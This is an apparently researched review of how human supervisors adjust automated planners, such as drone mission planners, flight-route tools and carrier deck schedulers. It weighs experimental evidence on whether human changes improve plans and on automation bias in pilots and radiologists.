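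Constraints work similarly, but they rule plans out. A pilot worried about the gap between the two Texas storms could mark it as closed and ask for the shortest remaining route. The pilot would not have to estimate the chance that the storms would merge, or explain merging to the program. Clare quotes Kirkpatrick and others, who argued that when nobody can model some aspects of a planning problem, it helps to let operators add constraints and request a revised solution.

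This makes constraints a good way to supply a missing fact, provided that the program has a way to express the fact's consequences. A supervisor can easily mark a no-fly area on a map, but can't easily enter the fact that targets have started hiding when they hear an aircraft. In OPS-USERS, the best the supervisor can do is guess where the targets are hiding and send a vehicle there.

MAPGEN, the NASA planning software that Bresina and colleagues describe, let staff edit constraints on the Mars rovers' daily activities. For example, if a scientist wanted a photograph of a patch of soil before the rover's arm disturbed it, staff could add a rule that the photograph comes before the arm work. If they later moved the photograph to the afternoon, the program could move the arm work too. Because the program could maintain the order without any information about soil, the scientist didn't have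 to recheck it after every change.

Because constraints persist, the planner will keep sending aircraft elsewhere if a runway reopens and nobody removes the constraint. In this case, the outdated assumption comes from the supervisor. Constraints can also accumulate until no plan meets them all. Clare describes scheduling tools that let people relax constraints one at a time to see how each one limits the plan. Loosening the weather limits on the Texas flight was an example of relaxing a constraint.

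Adding tasks one by one is slow when the planner's priorities differ from the supervisor's. Suppose the orders change from exploring to tracking, but the planner still favours exploration. The supervisor can add one target after another, checking each time what has dropped out of the schedule. Clare argues that it would take many rounds to reach the schedule the supervisor has in mind, and that changing the planner's weights would be quicker.

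### Changing the weights

The original OPS-USERS planner had a fixed objective function. It rewarded schedules for including more tasks, especially high-priority ones, and for getting vehicles from one task to the next quickly. Clare and colleagues replaced this with five goals that the supervisor could turn on and off during the mission:

- covering as much unsearched area as possible
- carrying out the search tasks that the supervisor has created, along with "loiter" tasks, which tell the armed aircraft to circle at a chosen spot
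- tracking known targets
- destroying hostile targets
- saving fuel

A goal gets a weight of 1.0 when the supervisor selects it and 0.05 when not, except that destroying hostile targets drops to 0.

Suppose the planner scores a schedule from 0 to 1 on each goal, multiplies each score by that goal's weight and adds up the results. A "wide" schedule scores 0.9 for area and 0.2 for tracking, while a "close" schedule scores 0.3 for area and 0.9 for tracking. The two schedules score the same on every other goal.

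| Goals selected | Wide schedule | Close schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Area only | 0.910 | 0.345 |
| Tracking only | 0.245 | 0.915 |
| Both | 1.100 | 1.200 |

A supervisor can switch the planner from the wide schedule to the close one with one click. The small weight of 0.05 on tracking mostly breaks ties. If two schedules both scored 0.8 for area, the planner would choose the one with better tracking, but better tracking could never make up for a large loss of area.

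Even a tie-breaking weight on attacking hostile targets would be dangerous. If an attack added 0.05 to the score, the planner would include one whenever an armed aircraft had no higher-scoring task. A weight of 0 prevents attacks from raising the score, but it doesn't prohibit them, because the formula doesn't penalize them either. As a firmer safeguard, OPS-USERS requires the supervisor to approve every weapon launch separately.

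Clare and colleagues tested two ways of selecting goals. Checkboxes let the supervisor turn on any combination, while radio buttons allowed only one goal at a time. They avoided sliders because people who start from a given number tend to adjust it too little, a bias called anchoring. For example, a supervisor might move a slider from 0.5 to 0.6 when 0.9 was needed.

On-off weights avoid this problem but can't express a ranking. Ten minutes into one of the experiment's missions, new orders made tracking the top priority, saving fuel the second and destroying hostile targets the third. Supervisors could use radio buttons to select tracking and effectively ignore the rest, or checkboxes to select all three, which the planner then counted equally. In the illustration above, selecting both area and tracking gives the close schedule. A supervisor who thought area was 20 percent more important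 couldn't give it a weight of 1.2 in either interface. With that weight, the wide schedule would score higher, at 1.28 against 1.26 for the close one.

Other designs allow finer distinctions. In the experiment by Forest and others that Clare describes, some interfaces had sliding bars for five factors, including risk and distance. Bruni and Cummings let users rank their criteria. Both systems were for planning before a mission, when people have more time to think about how much each factor should count.

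To use weights well, a supervisor has to know how each one affects the vehicles' behaviour, which isn't always obvious from the labels. In Clare and colleagues' system, giving high priority to area coverage made the vehicles skip the supervisor's own search tasks and stop actively tracking known targets. A supervisor who had just marked a suspicious valley might select "area coverage" to get it searched sooner and delay the search instead. Selecting fuel efficiency made the vehicles fly or sail more slowly, because their simulated fuel use rose with the square of their speed.

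Changing the weights makes sense when the planner's priorities are out of date, but works poorly when the planner is missing information, such as which storms will move. Increasing the weight on avoiding storms would push every route further from every storm, including the hundreds that aren't going to move.

### Calling a prepared routine

Operators often think in tactics, which are awkward to express as task lists or weights. Christopher Miller and his colleagues designed a system called Playbook around this idea. According to Clare and colleagues, its designers identified common tasks for unmanned vehicles, grouped them into "plays", and gave the operator a set of templates to choose from. The name comes from team sports, where a captain can call a play by name and the players already know their parts.

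A play for watching a road, for example, might have one aircraft follow the traffic while another stays high to relay messages. The supervisor would choose the play and the road, and software would select the aircraft and the times. One command could then replace a dozen search tasks and a change of weights.

The supervisor has to know which play suits the situation. This is probably easier to judge under pressure than whether tracking deserves a weight of 0.6 or 0.8, especially for someone who has trained with the plays. A play can also capture a method that the planner would be unlikely to find. For example, if the scoring formula counts only area and targets, an aircraft that relays messages adds nothing to the score, so an optimizer would send it to search instead.

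Designers have to write the plays beforehand, so the list may still contain nothing that fits a situation they didn't foresee. Clare and colleagues make this objection, saying that Playbook worked in an experiment but may be too limiting for complex and uncertain missions, because operators can only select plays and can't tell the planner directly what they want. A supervisor who could also add individual tasks would be less restricted, and could use plays to handle familiar situations quickly and individual tasks to handle unusual ones.

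### Taking manual control

The most drastic option is to stop using the planner for some or all of the work. A pilot can ignore the suggested route and fly a different one, and a drone operator might steer one aircraft while the planner controls the others. The person can then do things that no task, constraint or weight could express, such as following a vehicle that keeps doubling back under trees. Manual control is also the only option left if the planner crashes or produces nothing usable, as long as the controls still work.

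Steering a vehicle by hand is the most demanding option for the supervisor, who needs to know how to handle the vehicle and keep track of its speed, fuel and surroundings from moment to moment. The supervisor also takes over coordination that the automation normally does unseen. In OPS-USERS, the vehicles share their planned paths so that they don't collide or search the same place twice. A supervisor steering one of them by hand would have to stay clear of the others, or the system would have to keep updating the others on where that vehicle was going.

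Taking over a vehicle also leaves the planner with fewer vehicles to assign. If the supervisor in the auction example takes over Vehicle 2 to carry out task B, Vehicle 1 still does A and no vehicle does C. That may be right if B is more important than its bid suggests, but making B compulsory would have the same result and leave the supervisor free to do something else.

With this drawback in mind, Cummings and colleagues built OPS-USERS around goals instead of individual vehicles. They considered goal-based control critical for letting one person run several vehicles, because it reduces workload and saves the person's attention for decisions that need judgement. Their design also lets the vehicles continue with an approved plan when they lose radio contact with the ground and an operator can't steer them remotely.

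Control can be partly manual and partly automated. Clare describes research on adjustable autonomy, in which a person changes the level of automation during a mission, for instance from a planner that acts alone to one that waits for consent. In adaptive automation, the computer makes that change itself. Both are usually meant to keep the operator from becoming overloaded or bored. Moving to a lower level gives the supervisor more say in later decisions, but it doesn't change the planner's facts and weights, so any faults in them remain.

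## Do plans that people have changed perform better?

Supervisors' changes have improved plans in several experiments, mostly where the automated planner searched too narrowly or had too little time. In other experiments the changes made no difference or lowered the score, and company records show people improving some computed decisions and making others worse. Hardly any of this work tests whether a supervisor helps when something happens that the designers did not foresee, which is the claim that matters most for brittleness.

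### The OPS-USERS experiment

Cummings and colleagues ran the most direct test. They gave 31 people about half an hour of training on OPS-USERS and had each run three ten-minute missions. The system alerted the operator to a better schedule every 30 seconds in one mission, every 45 in another and every 120 in the third. The researchers held schedules back to keep these intervals regular.

Only nine of the 31 people followed the instruction to look at new schedules when prompted. The comparison covers these nine, whom the researchers call collaborators. The collaborators changed about 30 percent of the planner's schedules, usually slightly, by asking it to fit in particular tasks. They could also create their own search tasks.

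For comparison, one operator ran 27 missions, nine at each interval, while acting as a perfectly obedient supervisor. The operator opened the comparison display at every prompt, accepted the planner's schedule unchanged, usually responded within half a second, and never created a search task. OPS-USERS can't run a whole mission without a person, so these missions were the closest approximation to the planner working alone.

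| Measure | Collaborators compared with the obedient operator |
|---|---|
| Area searched | Up to 30% more, but no reliable difference at the 120-second interval |
| Targets found | Over 20% more at every interval, and up to 50% more |
| Tracking of known targets | No measurable improvement |
| Hostile targets destroyed | No difference |

The advantage in area searched disappeared at the 120-second interval (p = 0.411) because the obedient operator's results improved as the interval grew. Cummings and colleagues attribute this to the vehicles searching when they have no other tasks. When the operator approves new schedules less often, new tracking and attack tasks take longer to reach the vehicles, which leaves more time for searching. So part of the collaborators' advantage at the shorter intervals came from the planner replanning too often. On this measure, replanning every two minutes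 would have achieved about as much as the collaborators' changes did. It also wouldn't clearly have reduced the number of hostile targets destroyed, which didn't vary reliably with the interval.

The collaborators kept their lead in targets found. Targets move, so a valley that was empty five minutes ago may be worth searching again, and covering the most ground doesn't necessarily find the most targets. Cummings and colleagues think the collaborators were better at judging when to return to an area and when to abandon a plan that was going badly. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment didn't test it separately.

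Supervisors had little room to improve the other two measures. The planner already kept track of known targets between 79 and 99 percent of the time, and supervisors could help only indirectly, by looking for targets the vehicles had lost. Attacks followed a fixed procedure in which the armed aircraft shadowed a hostile target until the order to fire arrived.

The last row of the table is odd because the collaborators found up to 50% more targets but didn't destroy more. The researchers describe destroying as many targets as possible as the ultimate goal, and use the number found as a proxy for search quality. Perhaps few of the extra targets were hostile, or the operators found them too late in the ten-minute mission.

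### Who was compared with whom

Cummings and colleagues grouped participants by behavior rather than score. But the nine collaborators also performed significantly better than the other 22, so the comparison is between the planner and the best group of supervisors. In an organization that lets its staff change plans, weaker supervisors will change them too, at least at first.

The difference could be large. Suppose the nine found 30 percent more targets than the obedient operator and the other 22 matched the obedient operator. The average gain across all 31 people would be 9 × 30 / 31, or about 8.7 percent. If the 22 instead found 10 percent fewer targets than the obedient operator, the average gain would fall to about 1.6 percent. The figures for the 22 are invented, but the second case is plausible because Cummings and colleagues cite earlier research in which operators who refused to work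 with the planner lowered the performance of the whole system. Better training or selection might raise the share of collaborators, but none of the nine had military experience, which is a concern for a system meant for military use.

The nine may also have been better operators in ways unrelated to changing plans, such as identifying targets faster. A cleaner experiment would have had the same people run some missions in which they could change schedules and others in which they could only accept them.

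Using one person for the comparison is less of a weakness than it sounds. An operator who accepts every schedule makes no planning decisions, so a second one would have clicked on much the same things. This person also got far more practice in 27 missions than the collaborators got in three, and any benefit from that practice would have made the collaborators' lead look smaller.

A more serious problem is that the obedient operator differed from the collaborators in two ways, by never changing a schedule and by never creating a search task, and the experiment can't show which mattered. If the search tasks accounted for most of the difference, this planner needs someone to point out neglected areas, and revising its schedules may be a waste of time. A third group that accepted every schedule but could create search tasks would have settled this.

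### Did anything unforeseen happen?

An experiment can test brittleness only if it includes conditions the planner doesn't model, and this one seems not to have. The planner makes no allowance for evasive targets or lost vehicles, but the experiment's targets followed fixed paths regardless of what the vehicles did, and the vehicles couldn't be destroyed. Messages from a simulated command centre did change some targets' priorities during the mission, but OPS-USERS has a priority setting for every target, so its designers had plainly expected priorities to change.

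The planner's model of the targets was wrong in one small way. Its map spreads the probability of finding a target into neighbouring open cells, as though undiscovered targets moved at random, but the targets were actually heading for destinations. An operator who guessed where a lost target was heading could have done better than the map. Even so, the collaborators most likely succeeded because they made up for the planner's four-waypoint horizon, a limit the designers already knew about. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that a person can compensate for a short horizon, but very little evidence about how well people handle surprises.

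Results from ordinary missions can even be misleading about performance when something unexpected happens. The table below gives invented numbers of targets found by a planner alone and by the same planner with each of two supervisors. The second column gives the numbers found after the targets start hiding.

| | Ordinary mission | Targets hide | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 10 | 4 | 6 |
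| With supervisor A | 14 | 8 | 6 |
| With supervisor B | 10 | 8 | 2 |

Supervisor A is good at searching and finds four extra targets both in ordinary missions and in missions where the targets hide. Supervisor B finds four extra targets only when they hide. Researchers who ran only ordinary missions would conclude that B was useless, although B is exactly the kind of supervisor the brittleness argument is about. They also would not know how A would perform when targets hide.

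Cummings and colleagues say they studied "an admittedly narrow set of conditions," though these included a changing situation and time pressure. Clare and colleagues reviewed earlier work and found that most experiments on people working with planning algorithms had used fairly static problems, typically with known targets and reliable information.

### Guiding a search when the score is clear

One advantage of static problems for researchers is that, if everyone agrees on how to score a plan and the person and the computer have the same data, any improvement must come from a better search. Experiments on human-guided search, in which a person freezes parts of a plan and directs the computer to work on the rest, meet these conditions.

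The best-known of these problems is a delivery puzzle in which trucks with limited capacity have to reach customers within set time windows. The aim is to use as few trucks as possible. *Human-Guided Search* (Klau, Lesh and colleagues, 2003) reports results on a standard collection of these puzzles. The computer worked alone for 90 minutes, and then a person guided it for another 90. The resulting plans needed 11.88 trucks on average. The same algorithm without guidance needed 12.06 even after 20 hours, while the best plans known from any source needed 11.5. Guidance therefore closed about a third of the gap between the unguided algorithm and the best known plans, in much less time.

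The same team then tried a stronger algorithm on two other problems. Delivery involves delivering as many packages as possible within a maximum distance, and Crossing involves arranging the points of a diagram so that as few lines as possible cross. Four students with two to four hours of training guided the computer for ten minutes per problem. On average, the computer alone needed 61 minutes to match their results on Delivery and 79 minutes on Crossing.

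Ten minutes of a student's help would then seem to be worth an hour of computing. The detailed results, which Klau and the same co-authors published again in a 2010 journal article, are less flattering. They list how often the guided plan won or lost on 20 problems of each kind, and by how much on average. Multiplying these out gives the average difference in score, with ties counted as zero:

| Time for the computer alone | Delivery: guided wins and losses | Delivery: average difference | Crossing: guided wins and losses | Crossing: average difference |
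|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 16–4 | +1.24 | 14–3 | +1.55 |
| 20 minutes | 10–10 | +0.02 | 11–6 | −0.25 |
| 60 minutes | 8–12 | −0.48 | 10–8 | −1.15 |
| 150 minutes | 4–16 | −1.02 | 9–9 | −2.05 |

A plus sign means that the guided plans were better. With equal time, guidance clearly helped. But giving the computer 20 minutes instead of ten eliminated the average advantage on both Crossing and Delivery. On Crossing, the guided plans were still better more often than they were worse at that point, but the gap was larger when they were worse. The averages of 61 and 79 minutes are high partly because the computer took very long to match the guided plans on a few problems. On four of the 20 Delivery problems, it still hadn't matched them after two and a half hours.

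Computers are far faster now than in 2003, so the second row of the table is more relevant to a planner that can simply run longer. But a faster computer also helps the person guiding it. Klau and colleagues listed the effect of computing speed on the value of guidance as an open question.

People did better at packing rectangles into as little space as possible. The researchers let the computer work for two hours on each of 15 problems, which left its packings about 4 percent taller than the best possible. Users then tried to get one percentage point closer and succeeded every time, usually in about 15 minutes and always within 30. They could see which corner was already tightly packed and have the computer work on the others, or plan a repair that took several moves. The test favoured them somewhat, because they had a target score and the computer didn't. But users found it hard to guide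 the computer at all with a simplified version of protein folding, perhaps because the geometry is unintuitive.

In *Investigating Human-Computer Optimization*, Scott, Lesh and Klau (2001) studied which parts of the job people are good at. They asked three experienced users to do three tasks on delivery problems with 100 customers each. In the first, users chose which customers the computer should try to move to other trucks. In the second, they picked the customers whose reassignment could improve the plan. In the third, they decided only when to stop the search. The researchers concluded that people could identify promising parts of a plan and manage how much computing effort each received. They added that beating an unfocused search doesn't prove that people are better than software, since a program might learn to focus the search in the same way.

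These experiments support one part of the case for supervisors, that people can make up for weak search by the computer. Klau and colleagues also mention unexpected events, such as a truck breaking down after the plan is made. But their experiments included no such events, and the users were trying to improve the same score as the computer.

### When people pursue goals outside the score

The results are harder to interpret when people can change the planner's objectives. The six participants in the study by Forest and others made their best-scoring plans with fixed weights, but Clare and colleagues report that they gave their highest rating to the version with the most control over the weights. The participants found it more intuitive and trusted its plans more.

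Control may make people happier, but the lower scores don't necessarily mean that it makes their plans worse, because the participants also weighed risk and distance, which the score ignored. The experiment covered only planning before a mission, in sessions of up to 15 minutes. The plans were never carried out, so it couldn't show whether the safer ones were worth the lower scores.

Other tests of adjustable weights have found no clear effect on performance. People did about as well with Bruni and Cummings's missile-planning system as with a more manual tool, but took far fewer steps. In Clare and colleagues' experiment with OPS-USERS, letting operators select several goals at once instead of one made no significant difference to the mission results.

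### Expert rules on an aircraft carrier

Supervisors on an aircraft carrier's flight deck decide which launch catapult each aircraft uses and in what order returning aircraft land. When something breaks, they have to replan within moments. In *Comparing the Performance of Expert User Heuristics and an Integer Linear Program*, Ryan, Banerjee and colleagues (2013) studied how US Navy supervisors do this without software. After consulting more than two dozen experienced people, they condensed the supervisors' habits into nine rules, including changing the schedule as little as possible and spreading the work evenly over the deck.

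The researchers then simulated three emergencies and made new schedules either by following these rules or by using an optimizer that minimized the completion times of all the tasks, giving more weight to higher-priority aircraft. In the first emergency, a catapult failed while 20 aircraft were waiting to launch. In the second, 20 aircraft were returning to land when one began leaking fuel and another developed a hydraulic fault. In the third, one of 18 returning aircraft leaked fuel just as two others had to take off. The researchers ran each emergency 30 times with each method.

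The rules did better on 11 of 17 measures and the optimizer on three, with no reliable difference on the remaining three. This result is less decisive than it sounds, because several of the measures overlap and most of the differences were small. Missions took about the same total time in the first emergency. The optimizer's missions were shorter in the second, at 54.4 minutes against 55.5, and longer in the third, at 47.2 against 45.9.

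In the third emergency, the optimizer rearranged almost the entire landing order. Every aircraft that changed places lost a little time in the simulation, an effect that the programmers had not deliberately included and that the optimizer did not account for. The experts avoided most of this delay by following their rule of changing as little as possible, although nobody had calculated the delay. It changed which plan was best, and the experts' experience made up for its omission from the optimizer.

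In the second emergency, the rules moved the leaking aircraft forward 11 places in the landing order, while the optimizer moved it forward one. The optimizer only had to land the aircraft before its fuel ran too low, and one place was enough. The experts wanted it on the deck at once in case something else went wrong, such as another crash, which could close the landing strip for half an hour or more.

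Ryan and colleagues found no major loss of safety from the optimizer's narrower margins, and suggest that the schedule may have more slack than the experts assume. But 30 runs are far too few to settle that. If the narrower margins led to the loss of an aircraft once in 1,000 missions, there would be a 97 percent chance of seeing no losses in 30 runs. The experts' extra caution added about a minute, which may be worthwhile if it prevents such a loss.

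This study compares two ways of making a plan, but does not establish whether plans get better when a person adjusts them. The same operator used both methods, and no experts were asked to improve the optimizer's schedules. The simulation is also based on interviews, videos and visits, because the Navy publishes no detailed data on deck operations. The study does show that experienced supervisors know things about the job that can be missing from a reasonable optimizer.

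*Designing an Interactive Local and Global Decision Support System* (Ryan, Cummings and colleagues, 2011), an earlier paper on the same system, contains the best example of actual brittleness in any of these experiments. If a crew member steps over a warning line around a catapult, the catapult can't be used until that person moves away, usually within moments. The planner treated the catapult as permanently lost and drew up schedules without it. People following the experts' rules assumed that the crew member would move on. Their schedules for the launch emergency were quicker and scored better on a measure of collision avoidance, but the planner did better on both in the landing emergency.

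A person had to approve every schedule, but the mistake evidently still affected the results. Approval helps only if the person notices that a catapult is missing from the plan and knows why. In the 2013 results, the two methods no longer differed in the length of the launch mission, which would make sense if the programmers had fixed the fault by then. Supervisors are most valuable before anyone has found a fault like this, because once it is known, correcting the software is usually better than relying on them to catch it every time.

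### Overrides in companies

Companies' forecasting records can help show how often people change computed plans for bad reasons in ordinary work, which simulations can't show. The records contain thousands of cases in which a program predicted demand for a product, an employee changed the prediction, and the company later learned how much it sold. This is close to the record-keeping Meehl recommended.

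Robert Fildes, Paul Goodwin and colleagues analysed more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies in a 2009 article in the *International Journal of Forecasting*. Employees' changes to the forecasts made them more accurate on average in three of the four companies. Large changes tended to improve accuracy more, while small ones often reduced it. Employees also did much better when they lowered a forecast than when they raised it. They moved forecasts in the wrong direction more often when raising them, which suggests that they were too optimistic about sales.

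The broken-leg example would lead us to expect this difference between large and small changes. Someone who doubles a forecast probably has a specific reason, such as a sales promotion missing from the program's data, while someone who raises it by 3 percent may just feel that it looks low. But the size of a change is only a rough guide to the reason for it, and a large change based on a false rumour can do more damage than many small ones.

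Forecasting records have their own weakness, because employees choose which forecasts to change. Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha avoided some of this problem with a field experiment at a car parts retailer, published in *Management Science* in 2020. The retailer used a program to decide which parts to stock, and its merchants could override the program. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 percent on average, but they helped with products whose sales were still growing, where past data would have been a poorer guide to the future.

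In the formula for net gain, the merchants' needless changes to established products outweighed their good changes to newer ones. The obvious remedy is to let merchants override the program only on products where they tend to help, if the company can identify those products in advance. Unlike drone supervisors, merchants don't have to decide in seconds, and their mistakes in stocking car parts rarely lead to catastrophe. But if people with time to think make so many needless changes, there is little reason to expect fewer from a supervisor under pressure.

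### People working with AI more generally

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments in a 2024 meta-analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour*. The experiments, published between 2020 and 2023, measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better on its own.

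When people were better than the AI system to begin with, adding the system tended to improve on their results, but when the system was better, adding people tended to make its results worse. The losses from combining people and AI also came mainly in decision tasks, while combinations did better in tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image. Accepting or rejecting a schedule is a decision, while drawing up a new one with the planner's help is closer to creating something.

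These results are evidence against routinely letting people revise a planner's output, at least where the planner already performs better than they do. They are weaker evidence about brittleness, because an average over many ordinary cases gives little weight to the rare ones in which the AI system fails completely. The experiments also predate today's AI systems. As AI systems overtake people at more tasks, human changes will probably do harm in more of them, unless the people making the changes have information that the system lacks.

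## Can seeing the computer's plan first weaken the supervisor's judgement?

Supervisors who can change a plan may still accept a bad one, because seeing the plan affects what they look at next. In two simulator experiments, pilots who saw a computer's flawed suggestion chose it more often than pilots who planned without one. The groups were small, though, and only one of the differences was statistically reliable. Hiding the suggestion might not be better, because people who plan on their own make mistakes the computer would have avoided.

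The first of these experiments is the one that included the Texas storms. Layton and colleagues randomly assigned 30 airline pilots, who had flown an average of 9,300 hours for airlines, to three versions of the planning tool, with ten pilots each:

- With the sketching version, pilots drew a route by clicking on one navigation point after another, and the computer filled in the altitudes, fuel use and arrival time.
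- With the on-request version, they could also set weather limits and ask the computer for a route.
- With the automatic version, they had both of these tools, and the computer also showed them a route as soon as the case began, using its default limits.

All 30 pilots, in all three groups, could draw any route they liked. Those using the automatic version were told that they could accept the computer's suggestion, keep the original plan or develop their own. Everyone solved the same four cases in the same order, thinking aloud as they worked. The groups differed only in how much help the computer offered and when.

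### When the suggestion helped and when it hurt

The table shows how many of the ten pilots in each group made the choice described.

| Case | Choice | Sketching | On request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Portland to Northbrook | The computer's route north of the storm | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 2. Oakland to Joliet | A route north of the storm, which was faster | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| 3. Cheyenne to San Antonio | The computer's poor route between two storms | 1 | 3 | 4 |
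| 4. Albuquerque to New Orleans | A route north of the storm, as the computer suggested | 5 | 5 | 7 |

In Case 1, all 30 pilots went north of the storm, but six of the ten who sketched stayed farther away from it than the computer's route did. Four of them also drew routes on both sides of the storm before deciding, which none of the 20 pilots with access to computer routes did. Accepting the computer's route did no harm here, but the tool changed how pilots planned, and the difference in their final routes was far too large to be due to chance.

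The computer's suggestion was useful in Case 2, where strong headwinds made the southern side slower. Of the ten pilots who sketched, three never opened the wind display and four went south. None of the pilots with the automatic version went south.

In case 3, the Texas flight, the planner was brittle. Four pilots with the automatic version accepted the route between the two storms, compared with three of those who could request routes and one of those who sketched. Smith and colleagues were referring to these numbers when they wrote that one of the designs "caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor flight amendment."

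That is a strong claim to base on four pilots against one, and Layton and colleagues report no significance test for the comparison. If five of those 20 pilots would have chosen the eastern route with either tool, random assignment would have put at least four of them in the automatic group about 15 percent of the time. The researchers also conclude that the design could "induce" 40 percent of pilots to choose a poor plan, but one pilot in ten chose it without any suggestion. The 30-percentage-point difference is a better estimate of the effect, though a very rough one.

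The other pilots who sketched did not all find good routes either. One pilot's route went around the eastern side of the entire storm system and used 24 percent more fuel than the more reasonable western route.

In Case 4, the northern route saved about three minutes and 2 percent of the fuel, but it broke pilots' common rule of passing thunderstorms on the upwind side. Pilots with the automatic version went north slightly more often, but the difference was not significant. Layton and colleagues suggest that the computer's proposed route may matter less when there are few plausible routes to search. They also note that nobody could say objectively which route was right, since a third of the pilots thought the extra distance from the storm was worth the fuel.

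Whether to show the suggestion depends partly on how common cases like the third one are. Suppose the rates in Cases 2 and 3 held generally. On flights like the one to Joliet, where the southern route took about eight minutes longer, sketching would add an average of 0.4 × 8 = 3.2 minutes. On flights like the one over Texas, the automatic suggestion would make the poor choice 30 percentage points more likely. If a poor choice did as much harm as an hour's delay, sketching would be better overall only if more than about 15 percent of flights were like the Texas one. If it did ten times as much harm, the threshold would be less than 2 percent.

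### How the tool changed what pilots looked at

Layton and colleagues consider it too shallow to say that the pilots relied on the computer too much, because labels such as "overreliance" don't explain what the pilots did differently or how a designer could prevent it.

Their own explanation starts with how pilots sketched their routes. In Case 1, a pilot drawing a northern route reached a navigation point in South Dakota and had to choose between continuing along the north of the storm and starting the turn towards the destination. To decide, pilots zoomed in on that part of the map and saw that the turn cut close to the forecast storm. Several then wondered aloud whether the storm might move farther north than predicted, and picked the safer leg.

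Eighteen of the 20 pilots with access to computer routes never focused on that choice. They looked at the whole route on a map of the country, often without displaying the navigation points, and decided it looked fine. They could have zoomed in too, but nothing in their task required it. If this explanation is right, telling pilots to be more sceptical would probably help less than giving them a reason to examine the storm's edge.

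The researchers made the same oversight, judging the computer's route much as the pilots with the automatic version later did. They had predicted that automatic suggestions would make pilots think less about uncertain forecasts, but didn't realize before the experiment that this would matter in Case 1. Their explanation of Case 1 was therefore partly formed after the fact, though the pilots' comments support it.

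Case 3 is even harder to explain as blind trust. Nine of the ten pilots with the automatic version, which showed a suggestion at the start, worked out routes on more than one side of the weather, compared with five in the sketching group and three in the group that could request routes. Four of the ten still took the bad route.

Several of these pilots had found the western route but rejected it because the last third of the flight had moderate turbulence at some altitudes. They went back to the computer's eastern route without considering how uncertain the forecast was there. The psychologist Amos Tversky called this way of choosing "elimination by aspects", in which people rule out an option because it fails on a single criterion instead of weighing its overall merits against the alternatives. Another pilot, who had the on-request version, saw the same turbulence but kept the western route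 and raised the aircraft's altitude on that leg.

The suggestion seems to have served as a default. A pilot who had ruled out the west could return to a plan that looked finished, so he had no need to look for a third option. One pilot who returned to it said afterwards that he preferred the western route.

Sketching could lead to the same mistake. The pilot who drew the eastern route himself had chosen Amarillo as an early navigation point because it was farther from a nearby storm than the alternative. His next choice took him east, and he never compared the eastern and western routes as a whole. He, too, said afterwards that the western route was clearly better. Attention to individual legs had made other pilots more careful in Case 1, but here it led this pilot to overlook the larger choice.

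These results complicate the idea of the person as a safety valve, a strategy that Smith et al. describe as relying on people to apply their own expertise. Airline pilots know that storms can depart from forecasts, but a suggested route can affect whether they think of this at the right moment. A safety estimate therefore can't simply multiply the planner's failure rate by the error rate of people working without it. Suppose the planner proposes a bad route on 50 flights in every 1,000, and pilots working alone would choose that route 10 percent of the time. If seeing the route raises the rate to 40 percent, as in Case 3, pilots will accept 20 bad routes instead of five.

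### Following advice against the evidence

Psychologists have found automation bias in other tasks. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, had students monitor gauges that were always right during a simulated flight. Some students also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid missed an event, students who had it noticed the event 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for those without it. Students with the aid also followed its wrong recommendations when the gauges contradicted them.

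The consequences were more serious in a helicopter simulator. *Techniques For Improving Pilot Recovery From System Failures* (Pritchett, 2001) describes an experiment in which 12 US Army pilots handled a series of equipment failures with the help of an added diagnostic display. In the last scenario, the first engine was losing power, but the display reported a fault in the second engine and showed an instruction to shut it down, which would have left the helicopter without a working engine.

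The ordinary instruments contradicted this diagnosis. Five pilots ignored the display and handled the real fault correctly. Four shut down the good engine and crashed. Two began to follow the display but noticed the conflict in time. One reduced power on the good engine, stopped there, and landed, explaining that he "could not resolve the conflict." All 12 had correctly handled a similar failure earlier in the session.

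Pritchett had no group that faced this last failure without the false alert, so the exact number of crashes the alert caused is unknown. But a pilot who saw only the instruments would have had little reason to shut down the second engine. An alert is also more urgent than a suggested route, and pilots train to respond to alerts quickly.

Flying experience didn't clearly protect anyone's judgement. The helicopter pilots' results were spread evenly across levels of experience, and Layton and colleagues found no apparent relationship between experience and performance, though with such small groups they could easily have missed one. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80 percent of the time when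 the suggestion was correct and 20 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced did better, but their accuracy still fell from about 82 percent to 45 percent.

### Letting the person plan first

One remedy is a critiquing system, in which a person makes the plan first and the computer then points out possible mistakes. For example, a pilot might draw a route and get a warning that its third leg passes close to a developing storm. By then the pilot has already had to think about the problem, and the warning directs attention to one part of the plan without supplying a complete alternative.

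Stephanie Guerlain, Philip Smith and colleagues developed this approach for blood banks, where technologists have to identify antibodies in a patient's blood before a transfusion. Their software followed the technologist's work and commented when a step looked wrong. In *Interactive Critiquing as a Form of Decision Support* (1999), they reported that technologists made fewer wrong identifications with the comments switched on than with them off.

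Critiquing doesn't remove brittleness, because the critic's model is also incomplete. If it treated forecasts as certain, it would find nothing wrong with the eastern route between the two Texas storms, and might criticize the western route for its turbulence. A pilot who had already chosen the western route for good reasons would be better able to disagree than one who started from the eastern route. But a pilot who had chosen the eastern route would be falsely reassured. Regular users might also learn to draw whatever plans avoid a warning.

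*Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) reviews experiments in which people had to make a first decision before they could see an AI system's advice. This reduced overreliance, but it made the systems less pleasant to use and left people without support during that first decision.

Pritchett's second study is a more direct warning. Twelve airline pilots each flew six emergencies in a desktop simulator of a Boeing 747, including a cargo fire, a stuck rudder and a passenger's medical emergency. They had 15 minutes to plan a path to the runway and then flew it. Each pilot used only paper charts for two of the emergencies. For another two, the pilot also had a computer aid that predicted where the pilot's plan would take the aircraft and marked in red any part that exceeded the aircraft's limits. For the remaining two, the aid also supplied a ready-made plan that the pilot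 could accept, edit or delete.

Pilots took longer to land with the aid that only checked their plans than with charts alone or with the ready-made plan, and they rated planning with it as more demanding on every measure of workload. The plans they made with it took, on average, about a minute and a half longer to fly than the ready-made ones. In an overall comparison, the aid with a ready-made plan received 68 percent of the preference, charts 21 percent and the checking aid 11 percent.

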